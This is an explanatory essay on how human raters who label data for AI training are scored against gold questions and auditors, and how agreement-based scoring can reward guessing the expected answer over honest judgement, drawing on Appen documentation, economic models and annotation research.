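# Gold questions and auditor agreement: how scoring raters rewards guessing the expected answer

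## How raters are scored with gold items and audits

Gold items and audits are two common ways to check the work of *raters*, the people paid to label data or judge outputs for AI systems. A *gold item* is a task whose answer the buyer of the labels set in advance to score raters. An *auditor* is a person or model that rechecks a sample of a rater's finished work. Both methods compare the rater's answer with a *reference answer*, the answer that counts as correct for scoring. The share of checked answers that match is the rater's *agreement score*. A rater's bonus and job can both depend on this score.

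### What raters do, and why the buyer cannot see their effort

Some raters draw boxes around faces in photographs or mark the mood of a tweet, while others compare a chatbot's answers. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that AI developers need these comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The developer shows a rater a prompt with two or more responses and asks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". The developer then trains a second model to predict these choices and uses its predictions to train the chatbot.

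Hundreds of OpenAI contractors do this kind of work on real conversations, the journalist Joseph Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026). A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT responses.

The buyer often deals with these people indirectly. In Lambert's account, the developer signs a contract with a data vendor, agrees on long written instructions, and receives labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports that many raters in the United States work for "complex webs of contractors".

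The labels that arrive show what raters chose, and nothing about how carefully they chose it. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard: the rater bears the cost of effort, the buyer gets the benefit, and the buyer cannot observe the effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe it with a small model. Let *p* be the probability that a careful rater prefers response A to response B. Let *q* be the probability that a particular rater treats an item with care; otherwise the rater flips a coin. Then

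P(rater chooses A) = *q* × *p* + (1 − *q*) × ½

If *p* is 0.9, a fully careful rater chooses A 90% of the time, one who pays attention to half the items chooses it 70% of the time, and one who always guesses at random chooses it 50% of the time. A single label therefore gives almost no information about *q*. The finished chatbot's performance is no more informative, because it comes late and depends on labels from many raters, which makes it a noisy measure of any one person's effort.

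Raters who shirk do not all answer at random. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, hired raters through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and found several prolific ones who labelled without reading. Some answered at random, and others followed a fixed strategy to get through more items. The usual screen, an approval rate of at least 98% over at least 1,000 earlier tasks, does not catch such raters, because many buyers avoid rejecting bad work for fear of bad reviews. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), an anonymous rater who had worked for various AI companies told Cox of choosing responses at random or picking the worst one on purpose. This is only one person's account, but no single label would have revealed what the rater was doing.

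### The scoring, step by step

Checking against known answers is older than chatbots. In 2007, *Internet-Scale Collection of Human-Reviewed Data* listed human-labelled gold-standard data as one of the needs of automated web catalogues, for training and for monitoring quality. Buyers on online labour markets also used such data to test raters. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2010 experiment in which Le and colleagues gave raters one gold item for every four questions, warned those whose accuracy was too low, and blocked them if it stayed low.

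Gold items are expensive because somebody has to settle each answer with care. A small stock also becomes less useful over time, as raters who see the same items again start to flag them. In a 2011 paper, Oleson and colleagues at the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower proposed "programmatic gold", in which software generates the gold items. According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, this allowed more gold items per ordinary question at no extra cost. Appen, a large supplier of labelled data, later bought CrowdFlower's business, and Appen's documentation describes the scoring in unusual detail.

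Appen calls gold items "test questions". Its *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode* describes an entry quiz made up entirely of these items, which raters take before they earn anything. Raters who fail receive no pay and can never work on that job. A longer quiz filters out more guessers. If the pass mark is 70%, a person who guesses on ten yes-or-no questions has about a 17% chance of passing, but with twenty questions the chance falls to about 6%.

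The paid work that follows the quiz also contains gold items. A gold item that the rater cannot tell apart from ordinary work is a *honeypot*. According to Appen's *Quality Management*, raters work through pages of five to ten rows, each containing one honeypot. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* explains that the disguise matters because the buyer wants raters to behave on gold items exactly as they do elsewhere. A rater who could recognise the gold items could be careful only on those.

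Appen shows each gold item to a rater only once, so the number of gold items limits how much work a rater can do. If a job has 50 gold items, the low end of what Appen recommends, and ten rows to a page, the quiz uses ten of them. The other 40 are enough for 40 pages, each with one gold item and nine ordinary rows, so the rater has to stop after 360 ordinary rows.

Every answer to a gold item counts toward the rater's agreement score. If 17 of a rater's 20 answers match, the score is 85%. Appen calls this figure "accuracy" or a "trust score", but it measures how often the rater's answers match the job owner's. The owner also decides what counts as a match. For typed text, the owner can set how close the wording has to be, according to Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*. If a gold item contains several questions, one wrong answer makes the whole item wrong.

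Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings* explains that the buyer sets a minimum accuracy, and a rater who falls below it at any point loses access to the job. Appen also discards everything that rater has submitted and replaces it with work from raters who stayed above the minimum.

Raters can contest a gold item as unfair or incorrect, and the buyer sees what share of them missed it and what share contested it. If too many do, Appen automatically pauses the job. A buyer who finds a mistake can change the answer or switch the item off, and Appen then corrects the scores and readmits any raters removed because of the faulty item. But the decision is the buyer's, and they can also keep a much-missed item by marking it as reviewed and valid.

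An auditor doesn't need answers prepared in advance, because they review work the rater has already done. In Appen's *Guide to: Quality Assurance (QA) in Quality Flow Projects*, the buyer chooses what percentage of each rater's work to sample. The auditor accepts or rejects each sampled unit or, if the buyer allows it, edits the answer. The buyer can require the rater to acknowledge or dispute the auditor's feedback before getting more work, and a supervisor settles disputes. The auditor doesn't have to be an expert. Appen's *Guide to Setting Up Peer Review Workflows* describes checks by another ordinary rater, and Appen has a setting that stops people from auditing their own work.

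The same audit can produce different scores under different formulas. In an example from Appen's *Guide to: Advanced Options and Quality Assurance Classes*, an auditor checks four units and gives them severity marks of 0, 1, 0.2 and 0.7, where 0 means that nothing is wrong. The job's quality score is 1 − 1.9/4, or 52.5%. The acceptance score, which is closer to an agreement score, counts only units that the auditor accepted without changes. The auditor accepted one, edited two and rejected one, so the acceptance score is 25%. A small correction lowers this score as much as a rejection does. The auditor's edit also becomes the current answer, although Appen keeps the original in the history.

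Raters who do badly on these checks may have their work redone or miss a bonus. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a test of video models, inspected 20% of each batch of labels; if more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong, a different rater redid the whole batch. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contract with a fixed base wage and a bonus for raters whose checked sample passes a statistical test.

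Academic studies often use none of these checks. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed how research papers use people to evaluate long machine-written texts. It found that 6% of the papers filtered their data with methods such as attention checks, while 22% described some procedure for ensuring label quality. By contrast, Liu, Wang and colleagues call checking by experts the "current workhorse" of quality control in industry.

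### Where reference answers come from

One of Appen's teaching examples is a gold item about a tweet that mentions American Airlines. One question asks whether the tweet contains an airport code, which anyone can check by reading it. Another asks how the author feels about the airline, and Appen describes the reference answer as "our sentiment rating for the tweet". The buyer's staff supply that rating, yet a mismatch with it counts against the rater in the same way as a wrong answer about the airport code.

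Airport codes are one kind of answer that can be verified. Lambert gives two other examples, a mathematics problem with a known solution and a poem in which every sentence must begin with the letter g. In other cases, somebody has to judge. In an audit, the auditor, often a senior rater, makes the decision that becomes the reference answer.

Other buyers take the reference answer from the raters as a group. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, eight people labelled each post, and the researchers scored each rater by how often their label matched the majority of the other seven. They removed the low scorers and had the work redone. Agreement in the two affected batches rose from 0.746 and 0.710 to 0.866 and 0.908. Part of such a rise is automatic, because removing raters who disagree with the rest raises agreement among those who remain. Checking the removed raters' work by hand gave better evidence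 that they had not been reading. Group answers can also become gold items. Google's 2012 patent application, *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, describes choosing gold items based on raters' responses and accuracy, and dropping items that prove too subjective.

The newest source of reference answers is a language model. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of car adverts with their features labelled, had a model redo all 5,440 records in its checking set and scored 44 rater accounts against the result. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Pairs of human raters reached 0.64. Two accounts scored 0.03 and 0.23 against the model, and *Auto-Features* replaced their 30 records with the model's answers after a manual check of every affected record showed that both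 raters had plainly misread the task. Without that check, the low scores would have shown only that these raters and the model disagreed.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about what AI agents should keep private, gives the language model a smaller role. The model flags weak explanations, people review the raters with many flags, and only confirmed cases are removed from the data.

### Three jobs for one gold item

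Gold items can catch careless work, teach raters the guidelines and define the right answer. Buyers often want the same item to do all three, but these purposes can conflict.

The simplest purpose of scoring raters is to catch carelessness, and attention checks serve only that purpose. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, scattered checks through the work that told raters exactly which answers to select, so an attentive person could not fail over a difference of opinion. The researchers excluded one candidate who got two of three checks right, which was below the 80% cutoff. They also excluded a candidate who passed the checks but hardly agreed with the other raters on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively, with an average kappa of 0.13. Inattention was an unlikely explanation for that disagreement. The candidate had either misunderstood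 the task or viewed the comments differently, and kappa cannot distinguish between the two.

Gold items can teach raters only if the raters see the answers. When a rater misses one, Appen normally shows the reference answer with the buyer's reason for it. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tried five ways of improving the boxes that raters drew around faces, including bonuses and higher pay for harder images, and only gold items with visible feedback helped. Their best version, which added warnings and bonuses, raised accuracy by 7.5% over a baseline without visible gold. But raters who have seen the answers can pass them on, so Appen also lets buyers hide them, in which case raters learn nothing from a miss. Feedback can also pull raters' later answers towards the particular examples that the buyer chose, as Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves note in *A Survey on Task Assignment in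 Crowdsourcing* (2021).

The job of defining the right answer is easy to overlook because it hardly arises on factual questions. Whether the tweet contains an airport code doesn't depend on what the buyer wrote down, but when the question is about the mood of the tweet's author, the buyer's choice determines what counts as correct. Appen advises accepting more than one answer to such questions, for instance both "Slightly Positive" and "Highly Positive". Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that comparisons between chatbot responses typically have no true label at all, since different raters may legitimately prefer different responses. The buyer needs each rater's own careful judgement on these comparisons, and in that sense an honest report of it is the true answer.

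A missed gold item lowers the score by the same amount whether the rater was not reading, had misunderstood the guidelines, or was right when the buyer was wrong. This does little harm as long as the reference answer is correct, because the rater who wants a high score and the buyer who wants good labels are after the same answer. But when the reference answer is wrong, the rater has a reason to give it anyway, and the wrong answer may end up in the data.

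## Which answer earns the highest score, and when it is the true one

A rater who wants a high agreement score has to predict the reference answer. Basic probability shows when the honest answer is also the best prediction, and how much a rater can gain by answering differently when it isn't.

### The answer that pays best

Take a rater who has to say whether a social media post is hateful. Let *s* stand for everything the rater has to go on. That includes the words of the post and the guidelines, but also whatever the rater has learnt about the person who sets or checks the answers. If pay depends only on matching, the rater does best with the answer *a* that gives the highest value of

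P(reference = *a* | *s*)

where the bar means "given". An honest rater instead gives the answer with the highest value of P(truth = *a* | *s*). These are different quantities, and the answer that maximises one need not maximise the other.

For a yes-or-no question, one line of algebra connects them. Let *b* be the rater's belief, given *s*, that the true answer is yes. Suppose that among posts like this one the auditor misses a share *m* of the hateful ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. Then

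P(reference = yes | *s*) = (1 − *m*) × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) derived this relation in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* for machine learning programs learning from labels that are sometimes wrong. The same algebra applies to a rater trying to predict an auditor's answer.

If the auditor makes both kinds of mistake equally often, and less than half the time, the honest answer also has the highest expected score. With *m* and *f* both at 0.2, a rater who is 70% sure that a post is hateful should expect the auditor to call it hateful 62% of the time. The auditor's mistakes lower the rater's expected score, but "hateful" is still the higher-scoring answer on average. Menon and colleagues show that the error rate can vary between items, as long as it stays below half on every item and is the same whichever answer is true. The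 auditor may therefore make more mistakes on hard posts than on easy ones.

If an auditor makes one kind of error much more often than the other, the answer with the highest expected score may not be the one the rater believes. Suppose the auditor misses 40% of hateful posts of a certain kind, perhaps because they use slang the auditor doesn't know, and wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless ones. A rater who is 75% sure that such a post is hateful should expect the auditor to agree with "hateful" only about 46% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 is about 0.46. "Not hateful" therefore has the higher expected score, although the rater thinks it is probably false. With this auditor, "hateful" has the higher expected score only when the rater is more than about 82% sure. If the auditor missed more than half of these posts, even a rater who was certain they were hateful would expect a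 higher score for calling them harmless.

A rater has to know about the auditor's habit to benefit from it. A newcomer who doesn't know which way the auditor leans can do no better than answer honestly, but someone with months of feedback from the same auditor may be able to score higher by guessing the auditor's answer.

The same reasoning applies to questions with more than two answers. If the auditor's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong answers, the answer most likely to be true remains the best guess, as long as the auditor picks the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. On a rating scale, the mistakes may well be less even. An auditor who dislikes strong verdicts will often mark a response "slightly better" when "much better" is right, and a rater who has noticed this will avoid strong verdicts too.

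Even symmetric errors can reward the wrong answer when the buyer penalizes some mistakes more than others. A buyer who fears missing hate speech may want raters to flag every post with at least a 20% chance of being hateful, and may set penalties that would reward this if the reference answers were perfect. If the auditor is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, those penalties instead reward flagging every post with at least a 12.5% chance. To correct for this, the buyer would need to know the auditor's error rate on each item. Menon and colleagues prove that without such knowledge, only the 50% threshold stays correct when labels are noisy.

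### When misreporting is worth it

Raters don't always give the best-paid answer, because some items go unchecked and because most people dislike saying what they don't believe. Let *q* now be the chance that an item is a check, *L* what the rater loses by a mismatch, and *h* the personal cost of misreporting, in money. (The share of items that a rater treats with care, earlier written *q*, becomes η from here on.) An answer *a* carries an expected loss of *q* × *L* × (1 − P(reference = *a* | *s*)). The rater therefore departs from the honest answer when

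*q* × *L* × (gain in the probability of a match) > *h*

In the slang example, switching from "hateful" to "not hateful" raises the chance of a match from 46% to 54%, a gain of about 7.5 points before rounding. If the auditor checks one item in ten and a mismatch costs the rater $20, the switch is worth 15 cents on average. A rater will stay honest only if they would give up 15 cents to avoid a false answer.

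*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models a similar trade-off between private belief and expected penalty in X's Community Notes, where raters are scored against the crowd's own verdict.

*L* varies between raters. If a buyer removes raters who fall below a minimum score, a single mismatch barely affects a rater at 95%, but a rater one answer above the cutoff can lose the job. The pressure to guess is therefore strongest on raters near the cutoff. Some of them are careless, and others hold views that differ from the auditor's.

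Raters respond to what they believe the rate *q* to be. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers people who verify an AI system's output while the buyer plants errors for them to find. If they can partly recognise the planted items, the audit rate that matters is how likely they think it is that a given item is a check. The paper uses this to show that imperfect disguise still leaves some reason to make an effort, but the same substitution applies to misreporting. A rater who is fairly sure that an item is ordinary work risks little by answering it honestly. The false answers then stay on the gold items, where they do no harm because the buyer already has those answers. With a well-disguised honeypot or an audit of finished work, raters cannot tell which items will be checked, which makes them both work carefully and guess the expected answer on every item.

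As for *h*, Hafalir and Menzies (2022) add a reluctance to lie to the standard economic model of hidden effort. If that reluctance is strong enough, the employer can offer the contract that would be ideal if no behaviour were hidden. They also suggest that people may take the offer of an incentive contract as a sign of distrust and become less reluctant to lie. If this theoretical suggestion is right, *h* falls as scoring becomes stricter, which is when buyers most need it to be high.

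### A case in which care lowers the score

Liu, Wang and colleagues give a formula for how often a rater and an auditor agree when each has to choose between response A and response B:

P(match) = ½ + 2η(*p* − ½)(*p*ₑ − ½)

Here η is the share of items that the rater judges carefully, and the rater flips a coin on the rest. A careful rater prefers A with probability *p*, and the auditor (the "expert" in the paper) prefers A with probability *p*ₑ. The formula assumes that the two people choose independently on any given item.

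A careful rater and the auditor both choose A with probability *p* × *p*ₑ and both choose B with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*ₑ), so they agree with probability ½ + 2(*p* − ½)(*p*ₑ − ½). A coin flip matches any auditor half the time. Weighting these two agreement rates by η and 1 − η gives the formula.

Now let *p* be 0.8 and *p*ₑ be 0.3, so that four in five careful raters prefer A while the auditor usually prefers B. A fully careful rater matches the auditor with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 38%. A rater who reads half the items matches 44% of the time, and one who reads none and flips a coin matches 50%, so more care lowers the score. A rater who has worked out the auditor's usual answer and always gives it matches 70% of the time without reading any items.

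The 38% is an average over raters with different opinions. The four in five who prefer A match 30% of the time if they answer honestly and 70% if they answer B. The 40-point gain is worth 80 cents an item at the audit rate and penalty used above. The remaining fifth prefer B, so they lose no money by answering honestly.

Liu, Wang and colleagues call the quantity 4(*p* − ½)(*p*ₑ − ½) the degree of agreement between rater and expert. It is positive when the two lean the same way and negative, as here, when they lean opposite ways. They think it unlikely that an expert would lean against the raters on most items, and that seems right. But agreement can be positive on average and still be negative on some items. Suppose *p* is 0.8 on every item, and the auditor prefers A with probability 0.8 on nine items in ten and 0.3 on the tenth. A careful, honest rater then matches the auditor 65% of the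 time overall, which is better than chance, so the score appears to the buyer to reward care. On one item in ten, however, it rewards carelessness. A rater who gives the auditor's usual answer to each kind of item scores 79%.

When an auditor leans the same way as most raters, raters who disagree can also score higher by hiding their real preference. With *p* and *p*ₑ both at 0.8, a careful rater does better than a coin flipper, matching the auditor 68% of the time rather than 50%. But the one rater in five who sincerely prefers B matches 20% of the time, and would match 80% of the time by answering A.

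### Models of effort and models of reporting

Most recent models of how to pay raters for passing checks cannot show any of this, because they let the rater choose only how hard to work. In the contract that Liu, Wang and colleagues analyse, the rater picks only the effort level η and so cannot choose to always give the auditor's usual answer. The analysis also assumes that the degree of agreement is positive, so extra care always raises the score. The paper contrasts this with a 2024 model by Hao and Duan, in which raters misreport to pull the combined result towards their own interests rather than to please an auditor.

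Liu, Cai and colleagues also aim their bonus at effort. Their theory implies that good gold items should have highly certain answers and look like normal items. High certainty also helps protect honesty, because a rater has no reason to second-guess an answer that nobody disputes. But a score based on undisputed items only shows the buyer whether the rater was paying attention, not how the rater handles disputed items.

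Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, studies whether a firm should reward an analyst when the final version of a report, after a chain of reviewers has revised it, agrees with the analyst's first version. Ye finds that rewarding agreement rewards effort only if two probabilities add up to more than one: the probability that a correct first report survives review, and the probability that review repairs a mistaken one. If reviewers copy whatever they receive, the first is one and the second is zero, so the analyst earns the reward regardless of effort. If correct reports survive 90% of the time and reviewers repair 60% of the mistaken ones, agreement is evidence of good work. This matters for audits in which the auditor sees the rater's answer and only accepts or rejects it, since a hurried auditor may accept every answer. But Ye treats truthful reporting as a separate problem, so the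 analyst in the model has no choice but to report what the investigation finds.

Other models do include that choice. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay properly, which takes effort, or glance at its length and grammar, which takes none, and can then report anything. With some probability, a teaching assistant grades the same essay and the student's reward depends on agreeing with that grade; otherwise the reward is fixed. If the teaching assistants check often enough, each student does best by reading carefully and reporting honestly, whatever the other students do. The lowest rate of checking that achieves this is the one at which the extra reward a careful student can expect just makes up for the effort.

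This result strongly supports audits, but Gao and colleagues assume that the auditors, who are teaching assistants, give noisy but unbiased grades. The theorem doesn't cover a teaching assistant who regularly marks down unconventional essays, and a student who knew about the habit would have a reason to mark those essays down too.

When the auditor is biased, a penalty large enough to make the rater read carefully can also make misreporting worthwhile. Suppose careful reading takes effort the rater values at 5 cents per item and raises the chance of a match by 20 points. Then *q* × *L* has to exceed 25 cents to make reading worthwhile. Suppose also that misreporting on some items would raise the chance of a match by 7.5 points, as in the slang example, and that the rater would give up 3 cents to avoid it. Then *q* × *L* has to stay below 40 cents to keep the rater honest, so any value between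 25 and 40 cents works. But if the auditor's bias were stronger and misreporting gained 15 points, *q* × *L* would have to stay below 20 cents, and no combination of audit rate and penalty would make the rater both read carefully and report honestly.

The same problem arises in ordinary firms. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) found that workers whose pay depends on a supervisor's judgement have a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion. This reason comes from the firm's need to make them work, and a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest.

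*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the mechanism with a boss who wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of it. An employee can get a better estimate by studying the question. The boss has nothing else to compare the employee's answer to, so has to reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. An employee who knows nothing about that estimate does best by studying the question. But an employee who can find out what the boss thinks earns more by doing that, and this effort is useless to the boss. If the employee's study points to 70 and the boss is known to guess about 10 too low, the employee earns the most by reporting 60.

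The boss should therefore keep the estimate secret until the employee has reported. Overcoming Bias points out that real bosses with yes-men reveal their estimates first, and treats this as a gap in the theory. Buyers of labels have a more innocent reason for revealing what they expect. Raters need examples and corrections to learn the guidelines, but every correction also shows them a little more of how the auditor thinks.

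Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply to Prendergast that an optimally designed contract can produce both effort and truthful reports, so the two need not conflict. But an agreement score with a cutoff is much cruder than an optimal contract, and their result doesn't show that such a score can produce both.

### When matching the auditor is the job

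Audits are easiest to defend when the rater's job is to apply someone else's rules, as it is in much rating work. A company that asks whether a post breaks its hate speech rules wants those rules applied, not the rater's personal view of hate speech. The true answer is whatever the rules imply, so if the auditor applies them faithfully, P(reference = *a* | *s*) equals P(truth = *a* | *s*) for every answer *a*. A rater who sets aside their own opinion and predicts this auditor's answer is then doing the job the company pays for.

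*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of annotation. *Prescriptive* annotation asks raters to apply one belief, which the buyer has written into the guidelines. *Descriptive* annotation asks raters for their own beliefs, as a survey does. The better choice depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know how people see hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while an engineer who has to enforce a content policy needs prescriptive annotation. The paper argues that most datasets fall between the two because their makers never decided which they wanted, so the labels neither record a range of opinion nor follow one rule consistently.

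To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. The prescriptive group had detailed guidelines and said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group got the prescriptive question and a short definition but no detailed guidelines.

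| Group | Average agreement between raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters in the control group were asked about criteria, not feelings, yet they agreed with one another no more than the raters asked about their feelings did. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Raters applied a common standard only when they had detailed guidelines. A buyer who relies on the defence of audits therefore needs such guidelines, because with only a one-line definition, an auditor who marks an answer wrong is mostly comparing two people's opinions.

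The defence also depends on the auditor being faithful, and guidelines never settle everything. Facebook's rules for moderators ran to 300 pages in a version that a whistleblower shared in 2021, and Röttger and colleagues expect any guidelines to have gaps that raters must fill with their own judgement. The auditor has to fill them too. This is arguably still part of the job, because somebody has to decide the open cases and the buyer has given the auditor that role. That argument is good when the auditor's decision becomes a rule that every rater can read and every auditor follows, but weak when only that auditor knows of the decision and another would have decided differently. A fair test of which case applies is whether the buyer, shown the post and the guidelines, would uphold the decision.

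Buyers can rarely run that test from the labels alone. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that people who label data under guidelines normally don't record which guideline they used, and proposes recording it with each label. If auditors did the same, a buyer could see whether a correction was based on a written rule or on the auditor's own view, and a rater could dispute the correction on that basis.

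Röttger and colleagues say that disagreement under guidelines arises either because the rater applied the guidelines wrongly or because the guidelines were inadequate. They call for correcting the label in the first case and clarifying the guidelines in the second. Under an agreement score, every mismatch counts as the rater's error. A rater who meets an inadequate guideline therefore has a reason to guess how the auditor interpreted it, though reporting the problem would serve the buyer better.

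### Factual questions and questions of preference

The defence does not cover questions of fact, such as whether a tweet contains an airport code. An auditor can be wrong about these, but such mistakes are the easiest to correct because a rater can point to the text.

Many questions that look factual depend on an unstated guideline. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) collects examples. People labelling photographs have disagreed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". Image labellers in Venezuela made apparent errors because the Spanish translations of some English words cover slightly different sets of objects. In an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, some people judged whether an outfit had certain features, and others judged whether it broke a dress code that banned those features. The second group was less willing to say the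 outfit broke the code than the first was to say it had the features. A buyer who based gold answers on plain descriptions and then used them to score raters' judgments about violations would mark careful raters wrong.

On preference questions, if the true answer is each rater's own careful judgement, the auditor is just one more person with a preference. Even an auditor whose preferences were distributed exactly like those of careful raters would often disagree with an honest rater. The two would agree 68% of the time where careful raters split 80 to 20, and 50% of the time, no better than chance, where careful raters split evenly.

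This also makes carelessness hard to detect. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated, for four sets of preference data, how many items an expert would have to inspect to tell a careful rater from a careless one. In three of them most comparisons were close, and even the best possible test needed between 100 and 500 items to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, that could mean rechecking up to half of them. A company that could afford this, they remark, could hire the experts to do the labelling, and would then have to find a way of assessing the experts. (They prefer to check raters against their own earlier answers.)

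A developer may legitimately want a chatbot with a particular character, known to its auditors, rather than one that reflects everybody's preferences. The rating task is then prescriptive, and the developer should describe that character to the raters. An instruction such as "if both responses are correct, prefer the shorter one" turns part of a preference question into a guideline question, and an auditor can fairly enforce it. If the developer instead asks "which do you prefer?" and deducts points for the wrong preference, the answers neither survey the raters' own preferences nor follow a consistent standard.

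### The case for keeping disagreement

Some researchers want to go further and stop treating disagreement between raters as a fault. They call their approach *perspectivist*. Fleisig and colleagues describe the older practice as combining several labels for each item into one supposed truth and blaming the differences on hard tasks or poor raters. Perspectivists keep the differences because they carry information. A rater whose label is far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced or wrong. Someone who belongs to the community a post is about may understand it better than the other raters do, in which case the average needs correcting.

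*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, cites a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable populations in Chicago. Student raters and members of the community differed markedly over which posts were aggressive, and the community members flagged more. If a student had been the auditor, the community members would have scored badly. The review argues that the threat of losing pay makes raters suppress their own views and guess "what the requester wants", which is the answer that pays best.

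Some questions have plain factual answers, so Munir and colleagues go too far in calling ground truth an illusion. Their claim has more force for judgements of toxicity or safety, though how much it matters varies even there. The review cites work by Gordon and colleagues in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about toxic comments. That is a large share for the people those comments target. The choice of jurors made no difference to the other 86%, where a reference answer can be used as usual.

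A practical objection to perspectivism is that careless raters disagree too. Fleisig and colleagues accept this, and expect the approach to find limited use until someone develops ways to control quality without discarding dissent. One option they mention is to score raters only on control items on which no reasonable person could differ, which is close to the advice that Liu, Cai and colleagues give about gold items. Perspectivism is also expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing the spread of opinion on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters, and cite a study that collected judgements from 641 people on just 15 examples. A company with a policy to enforce also has to settle on one answer eventually.

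Both sides can accept scoring raters by strict matching when a question has a factual answer or a clear rule covers it. They disagree about items where careful people differ and no rule settles the answer. On those items, a mismatch is poor evidence against the rater, and deducting points for it encourages the rater to hide a view that the buyer may have wanted.

### Agreement is not accuracy

This dispute rests on a distinction that researchers in psychology and the social sciences draw between *reliability* and *validity*. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too many is reliable but not valid.

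Agreement between people measures reliability. The kappa of 0.78 in the prescriptive group shows that those raters applied the guidelines in much the same way. It does not show that the guidelines define hate speech correctly, since different guidelines could have produced the same kappa while classifying different posts as hateful. Röttger and colleagues argue that in descriptive work, agreement can at best show how subjective a task is, and cannot measure how well the raters did or how good the data are.

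Agreement with an auditor measures validity only to the extent that the auditor's answers match the truth. Scoring raters on this agreement can raise it while making their labels less valid. In the earlier case, four in five careful raters prefer response A and the auditor prefers B 70% of the time. If everyone answers honestly, two raters agree with each other on 68% of such items and with the auditor on 38%. If everyone learns to give the auditor's usual answer, they agree with each other every time and with the auditor 70% of the time. The dataset then records a unanimous preference for the response most raters thought was worse.

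## How scoring by agreement becomes a beauty contest

A rater who has to match an auditor needs to predict only one person, but when raters are scored on matching each other, each has to guess what the others will guess. Economists call this kind of game a *beauty contest*, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investors to newspaper readers.

### Keynes's newspaper contest

Chapter 12 of Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) describes a competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A reader who wants to win ignores their own taste and picks the faces that the others are likely to pick. The other readers do the same, because they want to win too.

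Keynes distinguishes several degrees of guessing. A reader could choose the faces they find prettiest or, at the second degree, those that most people really find prettiest. At the third, readers try to work out "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes believed that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

Keynes was writing about the stock market. It makes no sense to pay 25 for a share you believe is worth 30 if the market will value it at 20 in three months. He called forecasting the psychology of the market "speculation", and forecasting what an asset will yield over its whole life "enterprise". He thought speculation followed inevitably from the way the market was organised, not from the investors' characters. The same can be said of guessing by raters whose pay depends on matching.

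### One auditor or a crowd

Many agreement scores are not beauty contests. When one auditor with settled views checks the work of fifty raters, the auditor's answers don't depend on what the raters write or expect. Each rater only has to predict the auditor's answers, and how the other 49 answer makes no difference. It is as if the newspaper's editor had chosen the six winning faces in advance. Gold items work the same way, as do several auditors who each have settled views.

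In a true beauty contest, the reference answers depend on guesses. This happens when a buyer scores raters against a majority of other raters, as *Brexit Means Brexit* did with groups of eight. Suppose a post contains coded slang that each rater has a 30% chance of recognising, and anyone who recognises it is certain that the post is hateful. If the other seven raters answer honestly, there is only about a 13% chance that most of them will call it hateful, so a rater who recognises the slang is more likely to score well by answering "harmless".

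So far the rater is only predicting the answer of a crowd that judges poorly. But other raters who recognise the slang can reason the same way. Once they all answer "harmless", the chance that the majority says "hateful" falls from 13% to zero. An auditor who recognised the slang 30% of the time would keep doing so whatever the raters answered.

Auditors can end up in a beauty contest too. Appen lets buyers have ordinary raters check one another's work. If a checker's score depends on whether a second checker agrees, the first checker has a reason to guess what the second will say, and the rater being checked has to predict that guess.

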